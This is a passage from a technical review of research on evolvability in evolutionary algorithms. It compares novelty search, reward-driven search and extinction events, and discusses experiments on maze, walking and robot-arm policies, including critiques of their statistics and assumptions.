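The founder's bonus exists only while there are empty niches. Lehman and Stanley say they would expect no rise in evolvability if their model began with every niche full. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) used a 401 × 401 grid with wrapped edges, where each of the 160,801 squares was a niche. Starting from one organism, the population filled nearly all of them within about 2,000 generations. After that, average evolvability did not increase significantly.

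In this version of the model, residents' offspring take their places before newcomers do. An offspring that leaves its niche when all the others are full therefore dies. This should make evolvability a slight handicap, though probably too slight to matter in groups of five.

This seriously limits the founder argument, because most behaviour spaces in robotics are bounded. A maze has walls, and a robot arm has limited reach. Doncieux and colleagues point out that founding niches can explain why evolvability rises early in a search, but not why it should stay high after the search has covered the whole space.

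Lehman and Miikkulainen's own remedy was to wipe out, at intervals, the inhabitants of all but five randomly chosen niches and let the survivors spread. A lineage that holds 60% of the niches when an extinction strikes will supply three of the five survivors on average, and lineages that spread quickly after the previous extinction are more likely to hold that many. Although no organism can prepare for an extinction, spreading quickly improves its lineage's odds of surviving each one.

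Average evolvability kept rising in every condition with extinctions, whether they came every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations or at random intervals. More frequent extinctions produced higher evolvability. Milder extinctions also raised evolvability, but by less.

Lehman and Miikkulainen repeated the test with NEAT networks controlling a maze robot and a two-legged robot, in 60 runs per condition. On both tasks, populations were significantly more evolvable with extinctions than without, and the rebounds after extinctions grew larger as the runs went on. Extinctions every 600 generations also gave significantly better performance than no extinctions on both tasks, but other intervals did not do so consistently, and the researchers concede that users may have to tune the interval. The robots' mutation rates could also evolve, so some of the increase in evolvability may reflect more mutation.

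In a second paper, *Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events*, Lehman and Miikkulainen found that extinctions raised evolvability when combined with a divergent search, but brought no similar benefit to a search that converged on an objective. That fits the mechanism, because the survivors of an extinction gain nothing by spreading out again if selection rewards only one behaviour.

### Why novelty and a fixed goal should differ

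Novelty search may not need catastrophes to reopen a region, because changes in the novelty score have some of the same effect. When policies crowd into a region, its score falls, and when they leave, it can recover relative to other regions. Lehman and colleagues base their 2016 argument for divergent selection on this loss of novelty. In reward-driven search, a policy that reaches a high score keeps it indefinitely, but in novelty search a new behaviour scores highly only briefly, so a lineage can keep reproducing only if it keeps producing new behaviour. Any feature of the genome that helps it do so will spread along with the behaviours it made possible, a process biologists call hitchhiking.

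Lehman and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that hitchhiking works as well under selection for reward as under selection for novelty, even though an evolvable lineage should find improvements sooner. One is that reward doesn't distinguish between policies that have the same score but different prospects. For example, a robot may reach a point in a maze by replaying a memorised list of motor commands or by using a general wall-following strategy. The wall-follower is a much better starting point for further evolution, but both policies get the same reward. Only the success of their descendants could separate them, and under reward-driven search a successful genome usually takes over the population before that can happen.

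The other reason is deception, meaning that the reward can lead into a dead end. A more evolvable lineage then only gets there faster. Once a population is stuck, nearly every change in behaviour lowers the score, so selection starts to favour parents whose offspring behave as they do.

Lehman and colleagues extend the argument from single parents to populations. A search that rewards difference spreads its policies out, giving it many starting points, and the pressure on each lineage to keep changing improves the offspring available from each starting point.

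The argument is plausible, but its paper contains no simulations of its own. Its weak point is hitchhiking, because novelty is scored for a single policy, which can be novel by luck. Robot D in the earlier worked example scored highest because it was alone in its corner, and it would have scored the same if all its offspring had stopped where it did. Katona, Franks and Walker (2021) make this objection to all indirect methods, including novelty search and extinctions, in *Quality Evolvability ES*. Luck should average out over many offspring and generations, but only if lineages survive long enough, and fading novelty shortens the time each policy has to reproduce.

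The claim about reward is also hard to refute. Lehman and colleagues hold only that reward and evolvability have no consistent relationship, not that reward always lowers evolvability. Their claim is compatible with reward-driven search producing the more evolvable policies on one task, or even on several.

### Changing goals and gene networks

Biologists have long explained evolvability as a result of goals that keep changing. When the environment sets a new goal, a parent with varied offspring is more likely to have one that suits it. In a version Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005, the goal changes one part at a time, so evolution can reuse the parts it has already built. The biologist Andreas Wagner and his collaborators offer an apparently opposite explanation, based on robustness. If many genomes produce the same form, a population can spread across those genomes without losing fitness,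 and a mutation can then produce different new forms in different members.

Wilder and Stanley (2015), in *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, suspected that the two explanations concern different things, one the evolvability of individuals and the other that of populations. They tested this on simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. The genome is a table of weights, in which Wⱼᵢ is the influence of gene j on gene i. All the genes start switched on, and the simulation then updates them repeatedly:

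Sᵢ(t + 1) = 1 if Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Sⱼ(t) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The organism's form, or phenotype, is the on-off pattern the network settles into. With ten genes, there are 1,024 possible patterns. A network that never settles is not viable.

In a network of two genes, for example, gene 1 might activate itself with weight 0.5 and repress gene 2 with weight −0.4, while gene 2 activates itself with weight 0.3. If both genes start on, gene 1 receives 0.5 and stays on, while gene 2 receives −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and switches off. The pattern is then stable. Changing the repressing weight to −0.35 does not change the pattern, but deleting the connection leaves both genes on. Changes to the wiring are therefore more likely to produce new patterns than small changes to the weights. Wilder and Stanley made 500 mutations to the wiring of each individual and counted the distinct patterns that resulted, both per individual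 and for the whole population.

Adaptive selection gave an individual a score of 1/2ᵈ, where d is the number of genes that differ from a target pattern. Divergent selection gave a score of 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of individuals with the same pattern, so every additional copy halved the score. Each regime had 500 runs, with 100 individuals and 2,000 generations.

| Regime | What selection favours | Individual evolvability | Population evolvability |
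|---|---|---|---|
| Static | A fixed target | Below changing targets | Lowest |
| Changing, all at once | A new target every 100 generations | Second, with changing by halves | Same as neutral or slightly lower |
| Changing, by halves | A target with half its genes redrawn every 100 generations | Second, with changing all at once | Same as neutral or slightly lower |
| Neutral | Nothing | Low | Same as changing targets or slightly higher |
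| Divergent | Rare patterns | Highest | Highest, by a wider margin |

Changing targets made individuals more evolvable than drift did, but did not make populations more evolvable, because the individuals clustered in similar parts of the genome space and their mutants produced the same patterns. Under drift, 55% of mutations to the wiring led to networks that never settled, compared with about 8% in the other regimes. Even so, the drifting population as a whole reached at least as many patterns as the populations that evolved under changing targets.

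Wilder and Stanley conclude that adaptive selection in changing environments makes individuals evolvable, while divergent selection makes populations evolvable. Their results favour divergent selection more than this summary does, since it scored highest on both individual and population evolvability. Its lead was larger in population evolvability than in genetic diversity, which suggests that it guided the population towards genomes with many patterns nearby as well as spreading it out.

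Their divergent selection loosely resembles novelty search. It counts exact copies in the current generation, has no archive, and treats two patterns as equally distinct whether they differ in one gene or all ten. The measured effects are also small in absolute terms, with averages below eight distinct patterns per individual, out of 500 mutations, and below 45 per population.

### Uniform sampling

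*Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) proposes a different theory, that in the long run novelty search behaves like a uniform random search of behaviour space. The idea is intuitive, because the novelty score keeps drawing the population out of crowded regions. Uniform sampling would be valuable because an algorithm can only choose genomes, not behaviours, and the relationship between the two is complicated. The model was consistent with the results of a standard novelty search experiment.

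Uniform sampling of behaviour space would guarantee that a population's pooled offspring are varied, but not that individual policies are evolvable. For example, two populations could each have ten policies, one in each of the ten cells of a behaviour space. In the first population, every offspring lands in its parent's cell. In the second, each parent's offspring spread evenly over all ten cells. The offspring of both populations cover the space evenly in every generation, but individual reachability, the fraction of cells that one parent's offspring reach, is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second.

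Real populations are usually too small to occupy every cell. Doncieux and colleagues had only 100 policies for the 2,500 cells of their maze, so the population had to move to cover the space evenly over time. They attribute the continuing pressure for evolvability to this movement, which results from the constantly changing reference set.

A lineage can move through the whole behaviour space without being evolvable. If every parent's offspring all landed one cell to its right, the lineage would visit every cell, yet no parent would have varied offspring. The theory must also assume that policies capable of long moves tend to have varied offspring, which seems likely for neural networks but does not follow from uniform sampling.

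The sampling is not always uniform either. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, built a spiral behaviour space with 15 turns, where the distance from the centre is 0.01t and t is the angle turned. In one version the gene is t itself, which biases mutation. Adding 0.3 to the gene moves a policy about 0.01 along the spiral near t = 3 and about 0.27 near t = 90. In the other version the gene is the distance along the spiral, so a mutation of a given size moves a policy the same distance everywhere.

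The novelty score can be biased too. Neighbouring turns are only about 0.06 apart in a straight line, but policies can move only along the spiral, and near the outer edge the next turn is more than 5 units away by that route. Straight-line distance therefore makes policies on neighbouring turns look nearly identical.

Salehi and colleagues ran novelty search without an archive on all four combinations of gene and distance, 20 times each, for 1,000 generations with a population of 30. The search covered the whole spiral only when the gene was unbiased and distance was measured along the spiral. With the biased gene, the population got stuck near the outer edge. Mutations move a policy farthest there, so those policies were highly evolvable by any measure based on distance, but the search as a whole sampled the spiral very unevenly.

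An unlimited archive fixed the problem even with the biased gene and the straight-line distance. The population swept outwards, then back towards the centre, then outwards again in smaller and smaller swings. The archive worked by sending the population back over old ground, whereas it is usually said to stop a search from revisiting it. Archives capped at 50, 100 or 200 behaviours were too small to bring the population fully back, and reliable coverage took more than 1,000. Archives that large take a lot of computation, since every novelty score requires a search through the archive. The finding is consistent with the earlier maze result, in which a cap of 250 did no harm, because that experiment measured whether the search reached the goal, not how evenly it covered the maze.

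The spiral is a harsh test, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge. It has only one path between any two points, whereas a space with more dimensions usually has many.

### Learning from past environments

All of these arguments treat evolvability as a capacity for variety. The learning-theory account, which Watson and Szathmáry set out in 2016, instead explains how evolution could become better at producing useful variety. Selection cannot respond to future environments, so it is not obvious how it could favour a genome for its value in them. A learning algorithm faces the same difficulty with data it has not seen, and it succeeds when the new data share a pattern with the old. Similarly, if a feature of a genome helped to generate adaptations in many past environments, and future environments resemble them in the relevant way, that feature will probably help again.

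For example, a developmental program can build both legs from one gene for length, or it can use a separate gene for each leg. A mutation to the single gene gives an animal with longer or shorter legs that can still walk, whereas most mutations to separate genes give it a limp. An animal that needs new leg lengths from time to time is better off with the single gene, although its offspring are less varied.

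Katona and colleagues apply the account to artificial evolution, which they say needs the same parts as any learning process. These are varied data (tests of a genome's evolvability in many settings), a model able to store what evolution learns, and an algorithm that selects for evolvability. They warn that evolution in a single run may forget, because it cannot check whether a genome would still adapt well to an environment from long ago. They therefore prefer to test genomes in many environments at once.

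The second requirement matters most for neural policies. In biology, the developmental program stores much of what evolution has learned. In most work on policies, each gene is a weight and there is no developmental program, so evolution can store what it has learned only by moving to a region of genome space where nearby genomes happen to be good. Such regions exist. MAML, which Katona and colleagues cite, trains a large network's starting weights so that a few learning steps adapt it to tasks it has never seen. But MAML trains directly for that result on a set of tasks, so its success is no evidence that novelty search would find such regions by itself.

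Novelty search supplies something like varied data, since the sparse region that earns a high score changes from generation to generation. It is doubtful, though, that this is the right data. Every task is to reach an underused part of the same behaviour space, so policies mainly learn how to move around that space. That skill should transfer to a new goal in the same maze, but the case for transfer to a new body or a different kind of task is much weaker.

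The learning account also conflicts with using uniformity to measure evolvability. A population that had learned from its past would have more offspring where solutions used to be, so its uniformity would be lower.

### What carries over to neural policies

The abstract models prove that evolvability can rise without any competition to adapt, that it can stop rising when the niches fill, and that extinctions can start it rising again. They cannot show that any of this happens in policies with thousands of weights, because their assumptions may be false there.

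These models assume that evolvability changes slowly. In Lehman and Stanley's grid model, a lineage keeps the same evolvability for about 100 generations, and in Lehman and Miikkulainen's for about 200, which gives the fast lineages time to get ahead. In a neural policy, the same weights determine what the policy does and what its mutants do, so any mutation can change both. If a policy's evolvability changed as quickly as its behaviour, offspring would inherit little of it and none of these mechanisms would work. The correlation between parents and offspring in the small-network robots is encouraging, but those networks had only 18 connections with three settings each, so it may not hold in larger ones.

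Another assumption is that behaviour changes in small steps. On the grid, a mutation moves an organism by one square. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) shows that novelty search relies on a similar assumption. Novelty search breeds from policies in sparse regions so that their mutants will land there too, which assumes that similar weights give similar behaviour. According to the paper, this usually fails for policies, partly because a large enough mutation to a non-linear network can produce a very different policy.

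They compared novelty search with a related method in two environments, only one of which satisfied the assumption. In that environment, novelty search explored much like the motion-planning algorithms that robots use to find a path through unfamiliar space. In the other, performance depended heavily on details such as which policies the algorithm discarded.

A policy whose mutants spread widely across behaviour space would score very well on most measures of evolvability. But the founder argument assumes that where a lineage can go next depends on where it is now, and that would not hold for such a policy. A neural policy can therefore score as highly evolvable for a reason that has little to do with the process in the grid models.

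## Experiments that sample the offspring of evolved policies

The direct way to test the claim on neural policies is to evolve some, mutate each one many times, run the offspring and measure how much their behaviour varies. The experimenter then discards the offspring, so the measurement does not affect the search. Three studies did this, in 2011, 2020 and 2023. In most of their tests, selecting for novelty produced more evolvable policies than the alternatives. The clearest exception was walking on two legs.

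Measuring evolvability this way can take more episodes than the search itself. In their 2020 maze experiment, Doncieux and colleagues sampled 5,000 offspring from each of 100 policies, so measuring one population once took 500,000 episodes. The search tried 200 new policies per generation for 1,000 generations, or 200,000 episodes in all. This is the practical reason for hoping that selecting for a score that takes little computation, such as novelty, also makes policies more evolvable.

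### The maze and the walking robot

The earliest of the three studies, *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), used a maze robot and a two-legged robot. In biology, lineages that adapt readily to new niches are less likely to go extinct. Evolutionary algorithms generally lack this pressure, but Lehman and Stanley hypothesised that novelty search might supply it, because it rewards lineages that can keep producing new behaviour.

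Novelty search found better solutions than reward-driven search in both the maze and the walking task, but its policies were more evolvable only in the maze. Success at a task is therefore a poor guide to evolvability, even when the same method produces both.

Mengistu and colleagues later re-ran both tasks with the 2011 settings, as a baseline for a method that selects for evolvability directly. Their maze runs used 250 policies and 1,000 generations. Every 100 generations, they made 200 offspring from each policy and counted the distinct behaviours. Novelty search solved the maze in all 50 of its runs and reward-driven search in three of 50, and the novelty populations were significantly more evolvable.

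The difference in that comparison might come mostly from where the parents stopped rather than from their genomes. Most reward-driven populations end up in a dead end, and a robot in a dead end may have offspring that get stuck there too. A second comparison removes much of this problem by using only policies that solved the maze, all of which stop within five units of the goal. Mengistu and colleagues needed 600 reward-driven runs to collect 45 such policies, while the first 45 novelty runs were enough. The policies from novelty search were still more evolvable.

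The reward-driven solvers came from the 7.5% of runs that escaped the dead ends, so they are not typical. Those runs probably contained unusually evolvable lineages, which makes the result more convincing.

The re-run is not fully independent of the original, because it adapted the same implementation of NEAT and Lehman worked on both. When Mengistu and colleagues extended the runs to 5,000 generations, average evolvability appeared to level off under both novelty search and reward-based search.

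### Letting the mutation settings evolve

Lehman and Stanley attributed the walking result to fragility. Walking depends on delicate balance, so a small change to the network can make the robot fall. Suppose a walker's network has 20 connections, each with a 30% chance of mutating in any given offspring, and a change to any of the four that control balance makes the robot fall. Only about 24% (0.7⁴) of the offspring will keep all four unchanged.

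Their remedy was self-adaptation, in which each genome carries its own mutation settings. Mengistu and colleagues describe three pairs of settings, each with a rate and a strength. These settings mutate at fixed rates, because otherwise the rates would need their own rates, and so on.

Evolution can then protect some connections from mutation and leave others free to mutate. If the mutation rates of the walker's four balance connections evolve to zero, none of its offspring will fall because of mutations to them, and the other 16 connections can still vary the stride. However, the rates of all 20 connections can also evolve to zero, and then every offspring is a copy of its parent.

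In fragile tasks in the 2011 study, self-adaptation raised evolvability under novelty search but lowered it under reward-driven search.

The drop under reward makes sense once a population has found a decent gait. An exact copy of a good walker scores as well as its parent, while most altered copies score worse, so lineages that mutate less keep more descendants. Under novelty search, an exact copy earns little, so a lineage that stops mutating soon disappears. Lehman and colleagues point to 2008 work by Clune and others as another case in which a search for a fixed objective failed to make full use of control over mutation.

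The rise under novelty search is harder to interpret because some of the extra variety may come from higher mutation rates. Mutating the policies from both searches with the same fixed settings would separate the effect of higher rates from that of protecting the right connections from mutation.

Mengistu and colleagues used self-adaptation in all their walking runs, each with 500 policies and 2,000 generations. Novelty search produced significantly more evolvable policies than reward did, on average across the population and among the best walkers of each run. This supports the claim that novelty beats reward when mutation settings can evolve, but it doesn't test the effect of self-adaptation itself, because no runs left it out.

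### Five algorithms in three environments

The 2020 study by Doncieux and colleagues is the most thorough of the three. It dropped NEAT in favour of networks with a fixed structure, so that evolution could change only the weights, and it measured individual and population evolvability separately. The three environments were these:

- The two-gene toy problem described earlier, in which behaviour is a single number.
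- The hard maze, with a two-wheeled robot that has five distance sensors and two bumpers. Behaviour is the position where the robot stops after 2,000 time steps.
- A robot arm with two joints that can push a ball around a square arena. Behaviour is the ball's position after 300 time steps.

The maze and arm populations held 100 policies, each a network with two layers of ten units. In every generation the algorithm made 200 offspring and kept the best 100 of the 300 parents and offspring combined. The toy populations held 20 genomes and produced 40 offspring per generation. Each algorithm had 100 runs on the toy problem and 20 on each of the other tasks. All the algorithms used the same elitist scheme, so a good parent could stay in the population indefinitely. They differed only in how they chose which policies to keep and, for the two kinds of novelty search, in what went into the archive.

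| Algorithm | Which policies it keeps | Evolvability during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search, novel archive | The most novel; the most novel offspring enter the archive | Rises and stays high |
| Novelty search, random archive | The most novel; randomly chosen offspring enter the archive | Rises and stays high |
| Distance to explored area | Those farthest outside the region already explored | Sometimes rises early, then falls |
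| Random selection | A random draw | Fluctuates at a lower level |
| Reward-driven search | Those with the highest reward | Fluctuates at a lower level |

The distance-to-explored-area algorithm is a useful control because it also rewards being different. It draws the tightest convex boundary around all behaviours seen so far and prefers policies that land outside it. Once the boundary reaches the walls, policies on the edge score best, and a parent whose offspring stay there does better than one whose offspring scatter. Rewarding expansion is therefore not enough to keep evolvability high.

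Both versions of novelty search beat the other three algorithms on individual reachability, individual uniformity and population uniformity in all three environments. They also had higher population reachability in the maze and arm tasks, but their advantage on the toy problem was not significant. The choice of archive made little difference, though the two versions differed significantly in individual reachability in the maze and arm tasks and in uniformity on the toy problem.

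The reported p-values for individual reachability are all below about 10⁻²⁰. Doncieux and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results of two methods together and checks whether one tends to rank higher. With 20 runs of each method, the smallest p-value the test can give is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which occurs when every run of one method beats every run of the other. The maze and arm values must therefore come from treating something smaller than a run, probably single policies, as separate observations. Policies in the same population are often close relatives, so these p-values greatly overstate the certainty.

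The comparisons of whole populations are safer evidence that novelty search did better, though their p-values are larger. These are at most 0.006 for reachability in the maze and arm tasks and at most 0.011 for uniformity.

Population reachability is also easy to max out. In the maze, the pooled sample has 500,000 offspring for 2,500 cells, an average of 200 per cell, and novelty search quickly reached the maximum. On the toy problem, even random selection reached it. Individual reachability is harder to max out because each parent has only 5,000 offspring, or two per cell. Even a parent that scattered its offspring uniformly at random over an open arena would miss about 14% of the cells.

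Reward-driven search was at a disadvantage in these tasks. The maze is deceptive, and the arm earns a reward only if the ball lands in the goal, so until some policy succeeds, all policies have the same reward and selection cannot favour any of them. After a success, the elitist scheme keeps the successful policies for good. The results show what happens to evolvability when a reward-driven population gets stuck or finishes, which is fairly common, but they do not test reward-driven search while it is making steady progress.

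### Why the pressure lasts after the space is full

Evolvability stays high even when no empty niches remain, which the advantage of entering empty niches cannot explain. Doncieux and colleagues attribute this to the reference set, which changes as the population moves. Crowded regions then lose novelty, and neglected regions regain it.

For example, suppose a maze has four rooms, and the archive holds 8 behaviours from room A and 10 from each of rooms B, C and D. As a simplification, suppose a policy scores higher the fewer behaviours the reference set holds in its room. Two parents are in room A, and each has four offspring. The first parent's offspring all stay in A, while the second parent's end up one in each room.

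Seven of these ten policies are in room A, which brings its total to 8 + 7 = 15, while the other rooms now have 11 each. Selection keeps two of the ten. The rover's offspring in B, C and D have the three best scores, so both survivors come from the rover and the homebody's line ends.

If the survivors are the ones in B and C, and they have inherited the rover's tendency to scatter, their eight offspring land two in each room. With an unchanged archive, A now has 10 behaviours, B and C have 13 each and D has 12. The two offspring in A score best, so after two generations the lineage is back in the room where it started.

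If the reference set never changes, Room A, with 8 behaviours, always has the best score. All of the homebody's offspring land there, but only a quarter of the rover's do, so the homebody's descendants soon take over. Fixing the reference set therefore reverses which kind of genome is favoured, even though the maze and parents are the same.

If this explanation is right, the policies in a novelty search population should be young and should behave very differently from their parents. Doncieux and colleagues measured each policy's age, defined as the number of generations since it appeared, and its distance from its parent in behaviour space. Policies were significantly younger and significantly farther from their parents under novelty search than under the other algorithms, and this continued long after the search had covered the whole space.

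Under reward-driven search and distance to explored area, offspring landed far from their parents early on. Once the search had found the goal or reached the borders, this distance fell sharply, and the policies' ages rose sharply because nothing could displace them.

Random selection is the more informative comparison. It replaces policies quickly, because with 100 places for 300 candidates each policy has a one-in-three chance of surviving a generation. Yet its policies stayed significantly closer to their parents than those of novelty search did, so rapid turnover alone does not produce mobile policies.

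Policies were also older and closer to their parents with a random archive than with an archive of the most novel offspring. This fits the explanation, because a novel policy that immediately enters the archive becomes its own near neighbour in the reference set. Its novelty score then drops, and its descendants have to find new behaviour sooner.

None of this shows that the moving reference set causes the evolvability, so Doncieux and colleagues intervened on it. They used novelty search with a random archive, in the maze and arm tasks:

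1. Run the search normally for a fixed number of generations.
2. Save the archive and the current population as a reference set.
3. Replace the population with random policies.
4. Resume the search, but score novelty only against the saved set, with no new entries from the archive or the population.

A control followed the same steps but let the reference set keep changing after the restart. In both conditions, reachability and uniformity dropped sharply at step 3, as expected, because random policies had replaced the evolved ones. They soon recovered in the control but stayed low when the reference set was frozen.

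This is the strongest causal evidence in the three studies. The control also weakens the idea that evolvability comes only from colonising empty space, because evolvability rose again even though the new population had to compete against an archive from a full earlier search.

However, the intervention both stops the archive from growing and stops members of the population from lowering one another's scores, and either change could matter more. A frozen set also gives every behaviour a permanent score, which is effectively a reward, so the result amounts to another case of evolvability staying low under a fixed objective.

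Mobile parents do not necessarily have varied offspring, so the distance-to-parent results alone could not show that the policies were evolvable. The reachability results do show this, because individual parents evolved by novelty search had offspring spread over more of the space.

### One parent at a time

Gašperov and Đurasević asked whether stronger selection for novelty gives more evolvability. They reduced the search to a single lineage, which they call a walk. At each step one parent has 30 offspring, and one of these becomes the next parent. The next parent is always the most novel offspring in the most selective version, a random pick from some most novel fraction in intermediate versions, and a random pick from all 30 in the random walk.

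The task was Fetch Pick and Place, in which a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper can push or lift a block on a table. The experiments did not use the task's goal and described behaviour by the block's final position on two axes. Each configuration had 50 walks of 50 steps. Novelty was the distance to the 15 nearest neighbours among the siblings and an archive, to which each new policy was added with a probability of 10%.

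All the walks began at about the same evolvability and then diverged. At step 50, the rank correlation between the strength of selection and evolvability was 0.71, where 1 would mean that a walk under stronger selection always ended up more evolvable than one under weaker selection, and 0 would mean no relationship. The experimenters set the strength of selection, so the correlation must come from selection affecting evolvability rather than the reverse.

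Part of the correlation arises because evolvability clearly fell during the random walks, while even modest selection preserved it or raised it a little. In this task, much of the effect of novelty selection may therefore be to prevent that decline. Gašperov and Đurasević ask whether networks could be initialised to be highly evolvable from the start.

The 2020 study's explanation is that mobile parents leave more surviving offspring than other parents. That can't explain this result, because a walk has only one parent at a time. Selection acts only among siblings, so it can raise evolvability only if the most novel sibling also tends to have the most varied offspring.

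In this task, selection for novelty may raise evolvability partly by favouring policies that can move the block at all. Every policy that misses the block leaves it where it started, so all of these policies have exactly the same behaviour, and their offspring will often miss too. A policy that earns a high novelty score must have moved the block, and its offspring are more likely to reach and move it. Something similar may have happened in the ball-pushing task of Doncieux and colleagues.

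Gašperov and Đurasević also tried other ways of scoring novelty. One used the distance to all the lineage's ancestors, and another used the nearest-neighbour score without an archive. A third used a Gaussian kernel density estimate, which places a small bell-shaped hill on each known behaviour and adds up the hills, and preferred policies where the total was lowest.

Hills and nearest neighbours score policies in a gap differently. Suppose two known behaviours lie at 0 and 4 on a line, and k = 2. A policy at 1 is at distances 1 and 3 from them, and a policy at 2 is at distances 2 and 2, so both have the same nearest-neighbour score. With hills of width 1, the combined height (leaving out a constant factor) is 0.62 at position 1 and 0.27 at position 2, so the policy in the middle of the gap scores as more novel. This is true only if the hills are narrow compared with the gap.

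The density score gave the highest evolvability and nearest neighbours without an archive the lowest, but only one of the six pairwise differences was significant at the 0.05 level, that between the density score and distance to ancestors (p = 0.040). Comparing the density score with nearest neighbours gave p-values of 0.053 with an archive and 0.052 without one. The other three pairs all had p-values of 1. The paper also has a small inconsistency, giving the length of the walks as 50 steps but taking the values for this test from step 100.

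The density score also has an optional discount that makes the search avoid recently explored regions more than those it explored long ago. The changing reference set in ordinary novelty search has a similar effect. The discount would have been interesting to test, but Gašperov and Đurasević set it to 1, so old and new behaviours counted equally.

They list their use of one environment and one parent as limitations, and suspect that full novelty search would produce even more evolvability. They may well be right, since a population adds competition between lineages to selection among siblings, but their experiment did not test this.

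### Small networks and a shared behaviour space

The policies in all of these experiments are small, and most of the behaviour spaces have only one or two dimensions.

| Study and task | Policy | Behaviour space | Sample per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengistu and colleagues, maze | Small network that can grow | Final position, 2 numbers | 200 |
| Mengistu and colleagues, walking | Small recurrent network that can grow | 15 positions, 30 numbers | 200 |
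| Doncieux and colleagues, toy problem | 2 genes, no network | 1 number | 1,000 |
| Doncieux and colleagues, maze and arm | Two layers of 10 units | Final position, 2 numbers | 5,000 |
| Gašperov and Đurasević, arm | Two layers of 32 units, about 1,950 weights | Final position, 2 numbers | 30 |

The largest policy has about 2,000 weights. It is unknown whether these results extend to networks with millions of weights, where the relationship between weights and behaviour may be quite different. A grid with 50 divisions per axis is also practical only in two dimensions, where it has 2,500 cells. In four dimensions it would have 6.25 million, far more than any of these samples could fill.

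Walking is the only one of these tasks with a rich description of behaviour, and the only one where novelty search failed to raise evolvability. These two facts may be unrelated, since novelty search did have the advantage in walking once mutation settings could evolve. Still, the successes without self-adaptation all come from tasks that describe behaviour with only a couple of numbers.

The search rewarded robots for stopping in unusual places, and the experimenters then measured evolvability by counting how many places the offspring stopped in. Using stopping position for both selection and measurement nearly guarantees the result for population evolvability, though not for individual evolvability.

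Novelty search's advantage on individual reachability is therefore the more interesting finding, but it still concerns only variety in final position, which the search rewarded. An experiment could test whether the evolvability extends further by selecting for novelty in final position and then measuring variety in something else, such as the robot's route or speed.

### Fragile tasks

Walking is the best-known exception to the pattern that novelty search leaves policies more evolvable than reward does. Doncieux and colleagues add mazes with narrow corridors, where Shorten and Nitschke found in 2014 that novelty search left policies less evolvable. Doncieux and colleagues think both exceptions fit their explanation, because constant movement helps only if policies can survive moving from one novel region to the next.

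In their view, the trouble is that novelty fades quickly. If most of a policy's mutants are broken, selection may drop the policy before it produces a working one. Under elitist reward-driven search, a good policy stays until a better one appears, so it has many more chances to produce a working mutant.

The numbers from their maze experiment illustrate the difference. In each generation, 100 parents produced 200 offspring, or two each. Suppose only one mutant in ten can still walk. A parent that lasts one generation has two offspring, and the chance that neither can walk is 0.9², or 81%. A parent that lasts 50 generations has about 100 offspring, and about ten of them can walk.

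If this is right, more offspring per parent should help. With 30 offspring at once, as in the robot-arm walks, the chance that none can walk falls to about 4%, however briefly the parent survives. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that the number of samples contributed to both exceptions. The narrow-corridor experiment had a population of only 25, most of which may have crashed into a wall near the start. The walking experiment had 500, which they think may still be too few for such a fragile task.

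They offer this explanation after the fact and did not test it, since none of their three environments is fragile. Lehman and Stanley put more emphasis on the genomes, in which mutations easily break a delicately balanced behaviour, and their remedy was to let evolution protect the important connections. The success of self-adaptation fits both explanations, because protecting those connections also raises the share of offspring that can walk. Running the walking task with fixed mutation settings and many more offspring per parent would help to distinguish the two explanations. If novelty search then produced more evolvable policies than reward did, the shortage of offspring would be the more likely cause.

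The counting rule that Mengistu and colleagues took from the earlier studies also counts different ways of falling over. The walking results may therefore reflect how alike the falls were as much as how many offspring could walk.

Doncieux and colleagues also suggest that MAP-Elites may avoid the problem, because it removes a policy only when a better one turns up in the same cell. A policy that produces an unusual gait would keep its place no matter how many of its offspring fell over, and could keep producing offspring until one of them walked.

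## Experiments that move evolved policies to a new task

Evolvability matters mostly because tasks change, so several researchers have tested how well evolved policies adapt to a new task. Policies selected for novelty did better than random networks, but comparisons with policies selected for reward gave mixed results.

### From the hard maze to a larger one

Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, address the common criticism that novelty search is really a random or exhaustive search because it tries policies in no particular order until one works. Lehman and Stanley had replied that a search can keep producing new behaviour only by picking up skills, such as avoiding walls. If so, the robots should still have those skills in a different maze.

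Velez and Clune ran novelty search 50 times on Lehman and Stanley's hard maze and kept the first network to reach the goal in each run. They put a separate population of 250 copies of each network in a new maze, 450 units on a side instead of 200. A robot that had memorised its old route, right and up from the start, would hit a wall almost at once.

They did the same with three other kinds of starting network:

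| Treatment | Source of its 50 starting networks |
|---|---|
| Novelty search | The first solver from each of 50 runs on the hard maze |
| Reward-driven search | 50 solvers of the hard maze, which took 306 runs to find |
| Simple random networks | Random weights and a single hidden unit |
| Random networks of matched size | Random weights and as many units as the corresponding novelty network |

The last treatment controls for network size, because NEAT adds units as it runs and the novelty networks might explore better just because they are bigger. It matches only the number of units. The evolved networks could have recurrent connections, which give a network a kind of memory, but the random networks had none. Velez and Clune also tried networks from a search that assigned scores at random. These did about as well as the other random networks, so they left them out of the reported results.

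Velez and Clune scored each population in two ways. They measured area covered by dividing the new maze into 450 × 450 = 202,500 squares and counting those that a robot occupied at any of its 400 time steps. One robot can mark at most 400 squares, about 0.2% of the maze, and 250 robots can mark at most 100,000, just under half. They measured distance travelled as the length of the shortest route around the walls from the start to the place where each robot stopped, not the length of the path it drove, and averaged this over the population.

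Before any further evolution, the novelty networks covered significantly more of the new maze than either kind of random network. They did not differ significantly from the reward-driven networks.

Velez and Clune then ran novelty search on all the populations for 50 generations, including those from reward-driven search, and scored them every five generations. The novelty networks covered significantly more area than the simple random networks at every measurement. Their lead over the random networks of matched size was no longer significant in the last three of the 11 measurements. Their lead in distance travelled lasted for roughly the first half of the run.

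At generation 5, distance travelled fell for the networks from both novelty search and reward-driven search. According to Velez and Clune, this happened because no robot had yet stopped close to the start, so places there briefly earned high novelty scores and the populations lost some of their ability to travel far. When the map changes, novelty search can evidently also erode skills it has built up.

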